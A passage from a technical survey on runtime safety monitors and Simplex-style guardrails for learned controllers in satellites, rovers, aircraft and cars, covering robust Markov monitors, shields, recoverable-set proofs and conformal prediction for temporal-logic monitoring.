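Replacing each probability with a range can make the model more robust. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) does this for a monitor that estimates the risk of a violation from noisy readings. The monitor calculates the risk under every model that fits the ranges and reports the highest. If the real system is one of those models, the reported risk is never lower than the best possible estimate from the same readings.

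In one test, a simulated robot had to avoid another robot. A monitor with single-number probabilities underestimated the risk in almost half of the runs, while the monitor with ranges almost always overestimated it. Ranges are especially useful for situations that rarely occur in the data, where a simple count may give a badly wrong probability. In those situations the range stays wide and the reported risk stays high.

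This only partly solves the problem of changing policies. Skurka and colleagues calculate the ranges from observed frequencies, so the ranges narrow as data accumulate. After enough flights with the old policy, the range in the example would narrow to around 0.04 and exclude 0.2. Their method gives old data less weight when new data fall outside the range, which would widen it again, but by then the satellite would already have been flying with the higher risk.

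Skurka and colleagues' models also treat the policy as part of the system, with no separate probabilities for each action, so new policy weights can change any number in the model. Their proof that the ranges converge to the true probabilities requires the model to have the same states as the real system. The proof no longer applied when they withheld some of the variables, and in a small snakes-and-ladders game, even the monitor with ranges then underestimated some risks. A model with 100 regions leaves out far more information.

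Reed and Lahijanian calculate the ranges differently. They first use simulation data to learn how each action changes the satellite's state and to bound the prediction error. For each region and action, they then find the lowest and highest probability of reaching each of the other regions from any point in the first. In the example, the highest probability of a violation is 0.4, so the shield rejects the action. Even if a new policy made all of its visits in the dangerous tenth of the region, the probability would not exceed 0.4.

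The algorithm also handles risks that add up over many decisions. It removes actions until even the riskiest sequence of those remaining has less than a 5% chance of violating the formula. This limit covers the full period to which the formula applies, but only from starting states where the algorithm has found a low enough risk.

The proof assumes that the satellite's response to each action meets a mathematical smoothness condition and that random disturbances have a maximum size. Neither assumption concerns the network. The main theorem also requires the policy to choose the same action throughout a region, which a neural network may not do. But the bound should hold without this condition, because the calculation uses the worst state and the worst permitted action at every step.

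This method requires much more computation and is much more cautious. For a satellite with 35 possible actions, the model had 51,450 states and took 17 hours to build. The rule required the satellite to remain safe for the next two steps, each lasting a minute. The shield could guarantee this in 59.6% of the states, and in another 20.4% no action was good enough. The remaining fifth are presumably states that already violate the rule. When Reed and Lahijanian required safety at all times instead, the algorithm found no safe actions.

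Reed and Lahijanian simulated 1,000 satellites for ten orbits with a policy that chose actions at random. All of them survived with the shield, a better result than was guaranteed, and all failed without it.

The 17 hours matter less if engineers can build the model once and reuse it for every later policy. Operators already retrain schedulers often. *Deep RL for Fast Long-Horizon Operations Scheduling on NASA’s Carruthers Geocorona Observatory* (Zhang, Craig and Waldrop, 2026) describes a learned scheduler that the mission has used from the start and that operators can retrain on demand in under six hours. Rebuilding such a shield for each new policy would take almost three times as long as the training.

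A change in the satellite does require a new safety model, even if the policy stays the same. In *An Architecture for Trusted Long-Duration Satellite Autonomy*, Ludwig, Tuohy and colleagues propose switching to a different planning policy when a component degrades, and they simulated a reaction wheel with about ten times its normal friction. Their planner has no shield and learns to balance safety against its task during training. If it had one, the worn wheel would be a greater problem for the shield than the change of policy, because the safety model would still describe a healthy wheel.

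Ranges also can't make up for quantities that the model leaves out. Reed and Lahijanian's satellite model includes the charge, the wheel speeds, the rotation rates and the angle to the Sun, but not the time until the next eclipse. Two satellites that match on all of these can therefore have very different prospects if one is about to enter the Earth's shadow. A policy could still be unusually likely to reach a low charge just before an eclipse, as with the simpler model.

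### Glass Box and the next eclipse

A much simpler guardrail shows why an eclipse is hard to handle. Barma, Sanneboyina and Yadav (2026), in *Glass Box at Orbit*, propose a system that compares each command from an onboard network with fixed limits. It exists only in simulation. An action passes if it meets six conditions:

- the solar panels produce at least 0.5 watts more than the satellite would use
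- the temperature is between −20 °C and 70 °C
- the probability of a collision is below 1 in 10,000
- the battery charge is at least 20%
- radiation is not causing too many memory errors
- the network is sufficiently certain of its answer

After a minor failure, Glass Box substitutes a safe default action and reports the problem to the ground. After a serious one, it cancels the command.

Barma and colleagues also state seven LTL invariants, which are rules that must hold throughout the mission. Four connect conditions at a single moment, such as "if the charge is below 20%, the network does not run". The other three concern time and require the satellite to report an anomaly within two orbits, stay in safe mode until someone confirms its recovery, and regularly signal that its software is still running. Barma and colleagues used model checking to compare all seven with the six limits in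 advance. But by definition, Glass Box's decision depends only on the limits, and nobody can tell from a single command whether a report will go out within two orbits. An engineer would still need a monitor such as R2U2 to check the three rules about time during flight.

In Barma and colleagues' main example, a satellite is three minutes from an eclipse with its battery at 31%. The network outputs a request to analyse images for wildfires, which would use another 0.52 watts. The battery check passes because the charge is above 20%, but the power check fails because the satellite would use 4.22 watts and the panels produce only 4.20. Glass Box therefore postpones the analysis by six minutes, to what they call the "post-eclipse solar window".

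Six minutes later, however, the satellite would be three minutes into the eclipse, which can last about 36 minutes in an orbit at 550 km. The power check would stop the analysis again because the panels produce no power in the dark. Read literally, the check would stop every action during an eclipse, even one that saved power.

The battery check has the opposite weakness, because it uses only the present charge. Suppose the battery holds 10 watt-hours. The satellite's basic systems use 3.7 watts, or about 2.2 watt-hours over a 36-minute eclipse, which is 22% of the battery's capacity. Starting from 31%, the charge would fall to about 9% even if the network never ran. The satellite should have started to save power or recharge while its charge was still well above the limit.

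A better check would estimate the charge that the satellite needs now:

charge needed now = charge used during the eclipse + reserve − charge gained before the eclipse

With a reserve of 20%, the satellite in the example needs about 42% charge. Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub included a handmade shield with a rule of this kind in their 90-orbit tests. When the satellite was in sunlight with too little charge for the next eclipse, the shield made it recharge. It replaced only about 1.5% of the normally trained policy's actions, compared with about 6% for the computed shields. Slightly more satellites were lost with it, 0.33% compared with 0.2% or less, and it has not been proven safe.

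This rule may fail to protect the battery after a change of policy, depending on how engineers estimate power use in the dark. If they base the estimate on the old policy's behavior, a new policy that takes more pictures at night could exhaust the battery. An estimate based on the most power that any permitted sequence of actions could use would remain valid, but the satellite would have to recharge more often.

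Most of Glass Box's limits likewise concern the satellite and apply to any network, but the certainty check examines the network itself. It runs the network 20 times on the same input, randomly switching off some of its units each time, and measures how uncertain the combined prediction is. Barma and colleagues intend this to detect weights damaged by radiation, which would be an unintended change to the policy. They have not yet tested whether it does.

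This check needs access to the inside of the network, so it can't be used on a black-box policy. It also weakens their claim that the time for checking a command does not depend on the network's size. Their proof includes the time to compare the uncertainty with its limit, but not the time for the 20 runs that produce the uncertainty. The limit may suit only one set of weights. Retraining can make a network more or less confident without changing its accuracy, so engineers would have to set the limit again after each update, much as they would have to refit BetterNet.

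## Neural Simplex and Black-Box Simplex, which switch to a backup controller

The shields on the simulated imaging satellites could be misleading after a change of policy because their probabilities were averages. A guardrail avoids this problem if it checks the worst outcome of each command and has a backup controller that can keep the plant safe after that outcome. Engineers began building such guardrails under the name Simplex in the 1990s, long before anyone used them for neural networks. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), the original aims were to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software while it was running.

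A Simplex system has an advanced controller, a backup controller, and a decision module that chooses which of them commands the plant at each step. The advanced controller performs better, but nobody has proved it safe, whereas the backup is simple enough to verify. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. The instructor has to take over while braking still helps, so most of the design work goes into deciding when to switch.

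### Safe now and recoverable

A plant can be safe now even though its backup controller can no longer keep it safe. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) use the example of a rover whose backup controller brakes as hard as it can. At speed v and maximum braking a, the rover travels v²/(2a) before it stops. Their rover brakes at 1.6 metres per second squared, so it needs 0.2 metres to stop from its top speed of 0.8 metres per second. If it is driving at that speed towards a rock 0.1 metres away, braking can no longer prevent a collision.

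The recoverable set excludes such states. It is a set R of plant states with two properties:

- no state in R breaks the safety rule
- if the plant is in R and the backup controller issues the next command, the plant will still be in R one step later, whatever the disturbance

The disturbance is everything that affects the next state other than the command, such as drag or model error. Engineers have to assume a limit on its size. The decision module lets a command pass only if every state it could lead to under any disturbance within that limit is in R. If the command fails this check, the backup controller issues one instead.

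### The proof

A plant that starts in R never breaks the rule, and the proof is by induction over time steps. When the plant is in R at step k, the advanced controller's command either passes or fails the check. If it passes, every possible next state is in R. If it fails, the backup controller takes over, and the second property of R guarantees that the next state is still in R. Since the plant starts in R, it stays there at every later step, and no state in R breaks the rule.

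The proof holds for any sequence of commands from the advanced controller, so a change of policy can't invalidate it. The controller could be a frozen network, a network with new weights at every step or a random number generator. The proof also doesn't use probabilities, so a new policy may cause more or different disturbances, as long as each one stays within the assumed limit.

Take a reaction wheel with speed x, in arbitrary units. At each step, a command changes the speed by at most 3 in either direction, and a disturbance changes it by up to 1 more. The speed must stay within 10 of zero in both directions. The backup controller slows the wheel by 3, or by less if that is enough to stop it. From a speed of 10, this brings the wheel to somewhere between 6 and 8, so the whole range from −10 to 10 is recoverable. At x = 8, the check gives these results:

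| Command | Possible next speeds | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 to 9 | allow |
| +1 | 8 to 10 | allow |
| +2 | 9 to 11 | refuse, and let the backup command −3 |

If the real disturbance can reach 2, the permitted command +1 can take the wheel to 11. The induction was correct, but it assumed a smaller disturbance. Engineers only need to put the larger disturbance into the check, which will then refuse +1 at x = 8, because the backup can still bring the wheel from 10 to 9 or below. But if the disturbance can exceed 3, it is stronger than the backup and could eventually push the wheel out of any range, so no recoverable set exists.

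Real plants rarely have such an obvious recoverable set. For a pendulum balancing on a cart, Phan and colleagues solved matrix inequalities to find an ellipsoid of positions, angles and speeds that the system never leaves under the backup controller. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that engineers have used the same technique for automated landing manoeuvres of an F-16. A set smaller than necessary is still safe, but the decision module then rejects some harmless commands.

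### Neural Simplex retrains the network in operation

In early Simplex systems, the advanced controller stayed off after a refused command until someone re-enabled it by hand. Phan and colleagues' Neural Simplex retrains the network while the backup is in control, then returns control to the network.

While the backup controller is in charge, the network keeps proposing commands, which are not carried out. A simulator predicts where each command would have taken the plant, and the training algorithm scores the result and adjusts the network's weights. A command that the check would refuse receives a large penalty (−20,000 for the rover). The network regains control when the plant is far enough from danger. At full speed, the check intervenes when the rover would come within 0.41 metres of an obstacle, but the network regains control only at 0.81 metres or more, which prevents constant switching.

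For the pendulum and an artificial pancreas, Phan and colleagues instead returned control to the network only after a simulation showed that it would issue no command the decision module would refuse for about ten steps. The network's weights change only while the backup is in control, so the network that resumes is the one they simulated. If the weights could change between the simulation and the next command, the decision module would have to check that command separately.

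The simulated rover made 10,000 runs through a field of 12 round obstacles. The backup took over in 456 of them, for a total of 70,974 steps, and each step produced one update to the network. In a later test, several versions of the network controlled the rover without the backup, each from the same 1,000 starting points. Each test run ended when the rover reached its destination, ran out of time or received a command that the check would have refused.

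| Updates in operation | Refused command | Out of time | Reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100 | 35 | 865 |
| 20,000 | 79 | 49 | 872 |
| 50,000 | 43 | 50 | 907 |
| 71,000 | 8 | 22 | 970 |

Three million further updates of ordinary training helped much less, with 78 refused commands and 879 arrivals. Phan and colleagues argue that retraining in operation works better because it concentrates on states near the switching boundary, where the network makes its mistakes.

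The versions in the middle of the table also show why a learning policy needs a guarantee that does not depend on how well the policy performs. After 20,000 updates, the network's average reward was lower than before retraining, and it ran out of time more often. The final network would still have needed the backup in 8 of 1,000 runs, so retraining reduces interventions but does not remove the need for a backup.

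The artificial pancreas gives insulin to a simulated diabetes patient. Its backup can only switch off the pump, because nothing can remove insulin that the patient has already received. The software therefore decides whether a state is recoverable by simulating the patient without further insulin until blood sugar starts to rise again. Phan and colleagues deliberately trained the first network badly. The backup took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the following 9,600. Without the backup, the original network reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs and the retrained network in none.

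A separate experiment with the pendulum compared two ways of learning from a refused command. When the training algorithm received only the safe command that replaced it, the resulting networks issued an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs, on average after about 15 of 500 steps. When the algorithm learned from the refused command itself, with a penalty, the networks issued no unrecoverable commands in the same test. The satellite schedulers also learned poorly when training did not penalise the actions that the shield replaced.

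### Black-Box Simplex stores a plan that it has checked

For plants with complicated motion, verifying a backup controller can be as hard as verifying the advanced one. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, removed the need to do so. In their design, each step goes as follows:

1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
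2. The backup controller builds a plan, which is a sequence of commands that begins with the proposed one.
3. The decision module predicts where the plan leads. It accepts the plan only if the plant obeys the rule at every step and would continue to obey it forever if the last command were repeated.
4. If the decision module accepts the plan, it stores the plan and issues the first command. Otherwise it issues the next command of the plan it had stored before.

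The induction is now on the stored plan. The system must start with a safe plan, such as "stay parked". A new plan replaces the old one only if it is also safe, and what remains of a safe plan after its first command is safe too. The decision module therefore always holds a plan that keeps the plant safe from its present state. The proof does not depend on either controller, so engineers could retrain both without redoing it. If computing or checking a new plan takes too long, the decision module uses the stored plan.

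The safety theorem would hold even if the decision module rejected every plan. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, which states when the advanced controller keeps full control. Each of its commands must leave the plant in a state from which a safe plan exists, the backup must always find such a plan, and the decision module must recognise it as safe. Unlike the safety guarantee, this one may no longer hold after the advanced controller is updated, because it depends on the commands the new policy issues.

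A stored list of commands also handles disturbances worse than a verified backup does. In the wheel example without disturbances, the plan "+1, then 0 forever" takes the wheel from 8 to 9 and leaves it there. With a disturbance of up to 1 per step, the range of possible speeds grows by 2 at every step. After 11 steps it is 22 wide, while the permitted range is only 20 wide, so no fixed list of commands is safe forever. The verified backup avoids this by measuring and correcting the speed at each step. Fixed plans work better for plants that can stop and stay put. Mehmood and colleagues give the examples of a car that pulls over and a drone that lands.

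### Fifteen aircraft on a collision course

Mehmood and colleagues' largest test involved simulated F-16s that started evenly spaced on a circle and flew towards its centre. The advanced controller sent each aircraft to the opposite side, which would have caused a collision in the middle. The backup controller used neural networks derived from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The networks are a compressed version of a lookup table that took up hundreds of gigabytes. They give turning advice for two aircraft, so using them for more went beyond their intended use. Each aircraft ran them against every other aircraft and followed the advice about the closest one.

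Every two seconds, the decision module checked a plan for the whole group. The aircraft had to stay at least 1,500 feet (457 metres) apart and within the limits of the flight model. By the end of the plan, they also had to have been flying almost level and moving apart for several seconds. The initial safe plan was for all of them to fly in clockwise circles indefinitely.

With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them come within 175 feet of each other, whereas Black-Box Simplex kept them 1,602 feet apart. With 15, the networks alone caused a collision, whereas Black-Box Simplex kept the aircraft at least 1,500.5 feet apart. The group flew in something like a roundabout, although nobody had programmed one. With four, both systems were safe, but the networks alone kept the aircraft 5,342 feet apart and sent them on long detours. Black-Box Simplex kept them 1,600 feet apart and changed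 their paths much less.

These results show that two unreliable controllers can form a safe system, at least when the decision module's model is exact. The F-16 simulations had no disturbances, and the decision module used the same model that moved the aircraft. The checks may also be too slow. On a laptop, the simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft. Simulating 15 aircraft in turn on a single processor would be less than four times faster than real time, so the decision module could look only about seven seconds ahead in the two seconds between decisions. At the simulated speed, an aircraft takes almost a minute to reach the centre of the circle. A real system would need much faster checks, or it would keep falling back on stored plans.

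Checks take less time for simpler plants. In another test, with seven robots moving in two dimensions, a check that allowed for disturbances took about two milliseconds.

### Enlarging the recoverable set during operation

More recent work has kept the induction and tried to make the backup intervene less often. A recoverable set computed in advance is usually too small, because the methods for calculating it overestimate how far the plant might stray. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, start with a small set and enlarge it at runtime. When a command from the advanced controller would take the plant out of the set, the software tries to prove that the backup would be safe from the new states. If the proof succeeds, the software adds those states to the set and allows the command. If it fails, the software can look for a "patch",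 a short sequence of commands that leads back into the set, and add it to the backup controller.

Maderbacher and colleagues tested the method on a simplified racing car, using models of the Spielberg and Silverstone tracks. The backup steered the car to the centre of the track and stopped it. Computing the first recoverable set took about 20 minutes on a desktop computer. After that, an ordinary check took about 10 milliseconds, and a proof that enlarged the set took less than a second. The car needed many such proofs on its first lap and about 40 per lap on later laps. Searching for patches was much slower. Ten laps took 4 hours on one track and 18 on the other, so the researchers recommend doing this search in a simulator before deployment.

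Each proof concerns the plant and the backup, so the enlarged set remains valid when the advanced controller changes, but it may no longer cover the states that the controller visits. For example, a new policy that prefers the outside of a bend will leave the region that the old policy explored, and the software will need new proofs there. Adding larger blocks of states at a time reduces the number of proofs but makes each one more likely to fail. In 7.5 laps, a fourfold increase in the block size cut the number of successful extensions from 2,945 to 803, and the backup intervened 268 times instead of 123.

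Several other recent designs combine Simplex with learned controllers. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) uses a conventional controller as the backup for one trained by reinforcement learning, and allows the learned controller to be adaptive. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) constructs safe regions at runtime for systems with several candidate controllers. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still relies on a verified safe controller, but does not require it to do everything the learned controller can.

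### What adaptation can still break

The induction treats the check as instantaneous. On a real satellite, the decision module has to finish before the next command is due, and a network that learns on board may compete with it for the same processor. Neural Simplex does its training while the backup is in control. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* points out that the original Simplex design protects the plant only from faults in the advanced controller, and only if the backup and the decision module run correctly. If a training routine freezes the operating system, all three stop. Mehmood and colleagues suggest running the unverified controllers on separate hardware and setting a time limit for their outputs.

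An update can also change something that the backup uses. Suppose the new weights come with new software for estimating the wheel's speed, and it reports 8 when the true speed is 9. The decision module will allow +1, and the wheel can reach 11. The proof permits any change to the policy, but this update also changes the measurements the check relies on. A second copy of the software would not help if it made the same error. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes such shared faults as common in learned components and recommends different algorithms or different kinds of sensor instead.

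The limit on disturbances may also be wrong for a new policy, because engineers usually estimate it from experience with the old one. For example, a satellite in low orbit experiences more drag when it turns its broad side into the thin air. If a new policy holds this attitude more often, the disturbance on the wheel might rise from 1 to 2. On a road, other drivers may brake or swerve in response to a car that has learned to drive more aggressively. Phan and colleagues' tests did not include such reactions, because their rover faced only stationary obstacles.

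A temporal-logic monitor such as R2U2 could check the assumption about disturbances at every step. The assumption is G e, where e stands for "the last change in speed differed from the command by at most 1". A check on Schiaparelli's saturation flag could have exposed the mistaken 15 milliseconds in much the same way. A disturbance of 2 does no harm when the wheel is almost at rest, but it makes G e false and shows that the decision module is using the wrong limit. The warning might still come too late if the first large disturbance occurs at a speed near 10.

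Finally, a safe system may never finish its task. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) identifies the main obstacle to proving that a Simplex system finishes: it could switch back and forth between its two controllers forever. Maderbacher and colleagues saw similar switching in a simulation. One advanced controller kept pumping water into a pair of tanks, and the backup kept closing the valve to stop them overflowing, so the two alternated rapidly with the tanks nearly full. An update to a policy can cause such a deadlock without violating any safety rule, so a satellite could keep its battery healthy but take no pictures.

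### Backups that rely on each other

In a system with several learned components, one backup controller may depend on another. Phan, Yang and colleagues studied this in *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), using a simulated rover that had to visit a series of targets without running out of power or hitting an obstacle. A planner chose the next target and a navigator drove the rover there. The rover had no map, so it could not look up a route to a charging station.

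The planner's backup sends the rover back to the last charging station it passed. That is safe only if the planner knows how much energy the return will take, and the navigator's advanced controller makes no promise about this. The navigator therefore has its own backup, which retraces the recorded path and uses about as much energy as the outward journey did. When the planner switches to its backup, the navigator has to switch too. The planner must turn the rover back when the charge is no greater than the sum of

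- the energy used since the last station
- the energy to turn round
- the most energy that one more planning step could use
- the energy to retrace that step

In the simulation, the rover turned back with 29.07 units out of 100 and arrived with 0.07. The margin is this thin because the simulation used perfect sensors and motion, with the formula's allowance for errors set to zero.

The guarantee is an assume-guarantee contract, like those for Gateway. The planner assumes that the navigator can return within a certain energy budget, and the navigator guarantees this with its backup controller. The contract still holds when either advanced controller gets new weights. If the engineers had based the budget on how the navigator usually drives, a new navigation policy could have stranded the rover.

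Phan and colleagues also designed a version that must visit all its targets by a deadline. The planner hands control to the two backups when the time left is only just enough for them to finish the tour. This version needs a map of the obstacles so that the navigator can calculate how long each leg will take. Its guarantee goes beyond staying within a safe range, because it also covers finishing the tour on time.

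### Rules that depend on the past

Simplex can enforce a deadline if the recoverable set takes account of the time left. Suppose the reaction wheel has to obey a second rule: whenever its speed exceeds 8 in either direction, it must return to 5 or less within two steps. If h stands for "the speed is above 8" and l for "the speed is at most 5", the rule is

G (h → F[0,2] l)

The backup slows the wheel by 3 per step, but a disturbance can cancel 1 of that, so it can only count on 2. This gives the following recoverable speeds:

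| Deadline | Highest recoverable speed |
|---|---|
| none pending | 8 |
| two steps left | 9 |
| one step left | 7 |

At x = 8, the check must now reject the command +1, which it allowed before, because the wheel could reach 10 and still be at 6 two steps later. The command 0 is acceptable because it leads to 9 at most. The right decision also depends on what happened earlier. At speed 7, the decision module can allow +1 if no deadline is pending, but only −3 if one step is left.

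*Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Abate, Feron and Coogan, 2019) generalises this idea to all LTL safety formulas. It translates the formula into a finite-state monitor, with states such as "two steps left". The recoverable set then consists of pairs (x, q), where x is the plant's state and q is the monitor's state. The induction works as before, with (x, q) in place of x. The policy still does not appear in the proof, because the monitor's state depends only on the trace.

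They tested the method on a model car with a rule from the film *Back to the Future*. The car had to be travelling faster than 2 metres per second when it passed a clock tower 2.54 metres from the start. The backup could only brake to a stop before the tower, so to pass it, the car had to leave the states from which the backup could stop it in time. The decision module allowed this because the driver, a person with a game controller, had supplied a sequence of commands that would carry the car past the tower fast enough. When the driver then changed to an unsafe sequence, the software executed the stored one instead, and the car passed the tower fast enough.

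Abate and colleagues state the rule as (¬Tower) U (Tower ∧ Fast), meaning "not past the tower until past it and fast". "Until" requires its second part to come true, so a car that stops before the tower and stays there would violate the formula, though no finite trace could prove the violation. Their method guarantees only the weaker rule that the car never passes the tower too slowly.

To allow for disturbances, Abate and colleagues let the advanced controller supply a sequence of feedback laws, which choose each command from the measured state. This avoids the growing uncertainty of a fixed list of commands, but it creates a risk for adaptive networks. If a stored law runs the network to choose a command, updating the weights after the decision module has checked the plan changes the plan. The software must therefore store a copy of the checked weights and use it if it needs the plan.

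Maderbacher and colleagues also combine the plant with a monitor. Their method supports rules that must always hold, goals with a deadline, and responses with a deadline. In their water-tank example, the level in one tank must rise to 0.3 metres within 30 time units whenever it falls below 0.12. One advanced controller never added water, so the backup refilled the tank each time, just before the deadline became impossible to meet.

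### "Eventually" without a deadline

This approach fails for a rule such as "the satellite eventually sends its data", because there is no last moment at which the backup must take over. Suppose the backup can send the data from the present state. The decision module lets the policy wait one step, since the backup could still send the data afterwards. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the policy can postpone sending the data forever. The induction shows only that no violation has occurred so far, which is enough for a safety formula but not for this rule. Abate and colleagues exclude such rules for this reason, and argue that enforcing them would essentially mean designing a complete controller for the task.

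Riccardi, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization*, do that design work in advance but leave some choice of commands for later. Their main examples are "reach-avoid" rules, which require a system to eventually reach a goal and avoid unsafe states until then. They divide the states into regions, as in the satellite shields, and use ranges of probabilities. For each region, they calculate a set of permitted commands instead of a single one. Any policy that always chooses from these sets satisfies the rule with at least a specified probability, such as 0.9. The sets exclude commands that would delay the goal too long, so the policy can't postpone it forever.

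During operation, an optimiser chooses among the permitted commands, for example to save energy. If it finds no solution, any permitted command preserves the guarantee. A neural network could replace the optimiser if another component replaced every command outside the permitted set. The network's weights could then change without a new calculation. Riccardi and colleagues report that the extra freedom to choose among commands improves performance but slightly lowers the probability they can guarantee.

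Abate and colleagues' method enforces any LTL safety formula by including the monitor's state. Riccardi and colleagues therefore generalize too far when they contrast their own method with safety filters and shields, which they say can only enforce constraints or keep a system inside a set. The actual difference is that their method can give a probability for goals without a deadline.

In return, their proof needs a stronger assumption about disturbances than Simplex, which needs only a limit on their size. Riccardi and colleagues assume that each disturbance is random, independent of the others and drawn from the same distribution. This assumption could fail if a learned policy drives a car and its driving makes other vehicles crowd it towards an obstacle. Each push might be small enough to occur by chance, but a long series of pushes in the same direction would be unlikely to. A Simplex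 guarantee would still hold if its limit covered pushes of that size, but the probability of 0.9 might no longer be correct.

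## Predicting violations with conformal prediction

Shields and most Simplex systems need a model of the plant to work out what a command could lead to. A passive monitor needs no model, but it reports a violation too late for anyone to prevent it. Suppose a satellite's battery has to recharge by the end of each orbit. Operators would rather learn after half an hour that it probably won't, while they can still switch off a payload. BetterNet gave this kind of early warning on AFRL's CubeSat, but with no known error rate. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that attaches an error rate to a forecast, even one from a neural network.

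### How far a trace is from breaking a rule

A forecast of "true" or "false" leaves no room for a safety margin, so predictive monitors often use a logic that returns a number. Manganaris and colleagues trace signal temporal logic (STL) to a 2004 paper by Maler and Nickovic. STL has the same "always", "eventually" and "until" as MLTL, but each of its propositions compares a signal with a threshold and keeps the distance between them. From these distances a program calculates the formula's robustness, as follows:

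- "charge ≥ 20" has the robustness charge − 20
- "not" reverses the sign
- "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" the larger
- G[a,b] takes the smallest value in the interval, and F[a,b] the largest

A positive result means that the trace satisfies the formula, and a negative one that it violates it.

Take a satellite that records its battery charge every 15 minutes for one 90-minute orbit. The charge must never fall below 20%, and it must reach 40% at one of the last two readings:

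G[0,6] (charge ≥ 20) and F[5,6] (charge ≥ 40)

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge (%) | 45 | 38 | 31 | 26 | 29 | 37 | 44 |
| Charge − 20 | 25 | 18 | 11 | 6 | 9 | 17 | 24 |
| Charge − 40 | | | | | | −3 | 4 |

The smallest number in the "Charge − 20" row is 6, and the largest in the last row is 4. "And" takes the smaller of the two, so the robustness is 4 percentage points. If every reading had been 5 points lower, the final charge would have been 39% and the satellite would have broken the rule.

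Some formulas combine quantities with different units, such as a charge in per cent and an angle in degrees. An engineer then has to decide how many degrees count as much as one percentage point of charge. This choice changes the robustness value but never its sign.

### From forecast errors to a safety margin

Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, use robustness to build a monitor that looks ahead. Their more direct method has five steps:

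1. Record many runs of the system, and set some of them aside for calibration.
2. Train a predictor on the other runs. It receives the readings up to a chosen moment and predicts the rest of the run.
3. For each calibration run, calculate the robustness of the observed beginning plus the predicted rest, and subtract the robustness of what really happened. The result is the forecast error, which is positive if the forecast was too optimistic.
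4. Sort the errors and choose one of the largest as the margin C.
5. In a new run, predict the robustness and subtract C. If the result is above zero, the monitor clears the run. Otherwise it gives a warning.

Suppose the orbit in the table is a calibration run and the predictor forecasts at step 2. From the observed charges of 45, 38 and 31, it predicts 27, 30, 39 and 47. The predicted robustness is 7 and the true value is 4, so the forecast error is 3.

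If there are K calibration runs and the engineer accepts an error rate of δ, the margin is the p-th smallest error, where

p = (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up

With 99 calibration runs and an error rate of 5%, p is 100 × 0.95 = 95. Suppose the 95th smallest error is 4 points. A new run with a predicted robustness of 7 then has a lower bound of 3, so the monitor clears it. A run with a predicted robustness of 3 has a lower bound of −1, so the monitor issues a warning.

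### Why the 95th smallest error is enough

The proof requires only that the runs be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. Independent runs of the same system under the same conditions are exchangeable.

Put the new run together with the 99 calibration runs and rank all 100 errors from smallest to largest. Because the runs are exchangeable, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It exceeds the margin only if it is larger than at least 95 of the calibration errors, so its rank must be 96, 97, 98, 99 or 100. The probability of that is 5 in 100. (Ties between errors can only make it smaller.) With a probability of at least 95%, therefore,

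true robustness ≥ predicted robustness − C

If the right-hand side is positive, the run satisfies the rule unless its error is one of the 5% that exceed the margin.

The proof does not require a good predictor or any particular distribution of errors. A bad predictor makes larger errors, which lead to a larger margin and more warnings. The calculation uses no information about the controller, so the method suits a black-box policy. A 5% guarantee requires at least 19 calibration runs, because with fewer, p is larger than the number of errors and no finite margin is enough.

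### What the 5% is an average of

The 5% probability is an average over both the random choice of calibration runs and the new run. An engineer who happens to draw 99 easy runs gets a margin that is too small, and it stays too small for every later run. With 99 runs, the true error rate of a given margin typically differs from 5% by about two percentage points.

The guarantee also holds only on average across situations. Suppose one orbit in ten includes an unusually long eclipse, which the predictor handles badly. The error rate could be 41% in those orbits and 1% in all the others, and the average would still be 5%. Some later versions divide each error by its expected size, which widens the margin in situations that are hard to predict, but their guarantee is still an average.

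Another limitation is that Lindemann and colleagues' proof only shows that at most 5% of all runs are cleared by the monitor and then break the rule. Their theorem is worded as if each cleared run had a 95% chance of obeying the rule, but they note that their probabilities are unconditional. If the monitor clears just one run in ten, those 5% could make up half of the cleared runs. An engineer should therefore check how often the monitor clears a run before relying on its answer.

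The guarantee does not limit false alarms, because C measures only how far the forecasts were too optimistic. It also covers only one forecast per run. A monitor that makes ten forecasts, each with its own margin and a 5% error rate, could be wrong at least once in up to half of all runs. An engineer can avoid this by calibrating on each run's largest error across the ten forecasts, which gives a single, larger margin for the whole run.

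### Tests on an F-16 and a self-driving car

Lindemann and colleagues tested the method in two simulators, with an error rate of 5% and 100 test runs for each controller. In the first, an F-16 performed a manoeuvre to avoid hitting the ground. The rule required its altitude to stay at or above 750 metres for the next 200 time steps, or two seconds. They trained the predictor on 1,520 runs and calibrated the margin on 5,680.

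In the second simulator, two neural networks each steered a car through a long left turn. One had learned by imitating example drives, and the other used a control barrier function, also learned from examples. Each had 700 training runs and 200 calibration runs. After the first ten seconds, the lane rule limited the car's distance from the centre of the lane to 2.25 (presumably metres). Under the recovery rule, whenever that distance reached 1.25, the car had five seconds to begin a five-second stretch at 1.25 or less.

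| Controller and rule | Runs with an error within the margin | Runs cleared that broke the rule |
|---|---|---|
| F-16, altitude | 96 | 0 |
| Imitation network, lane | 95 | 1 |
| Barrier network, lane | 95 | 0 |
| Imitation network, recovery | 98 | 1 |
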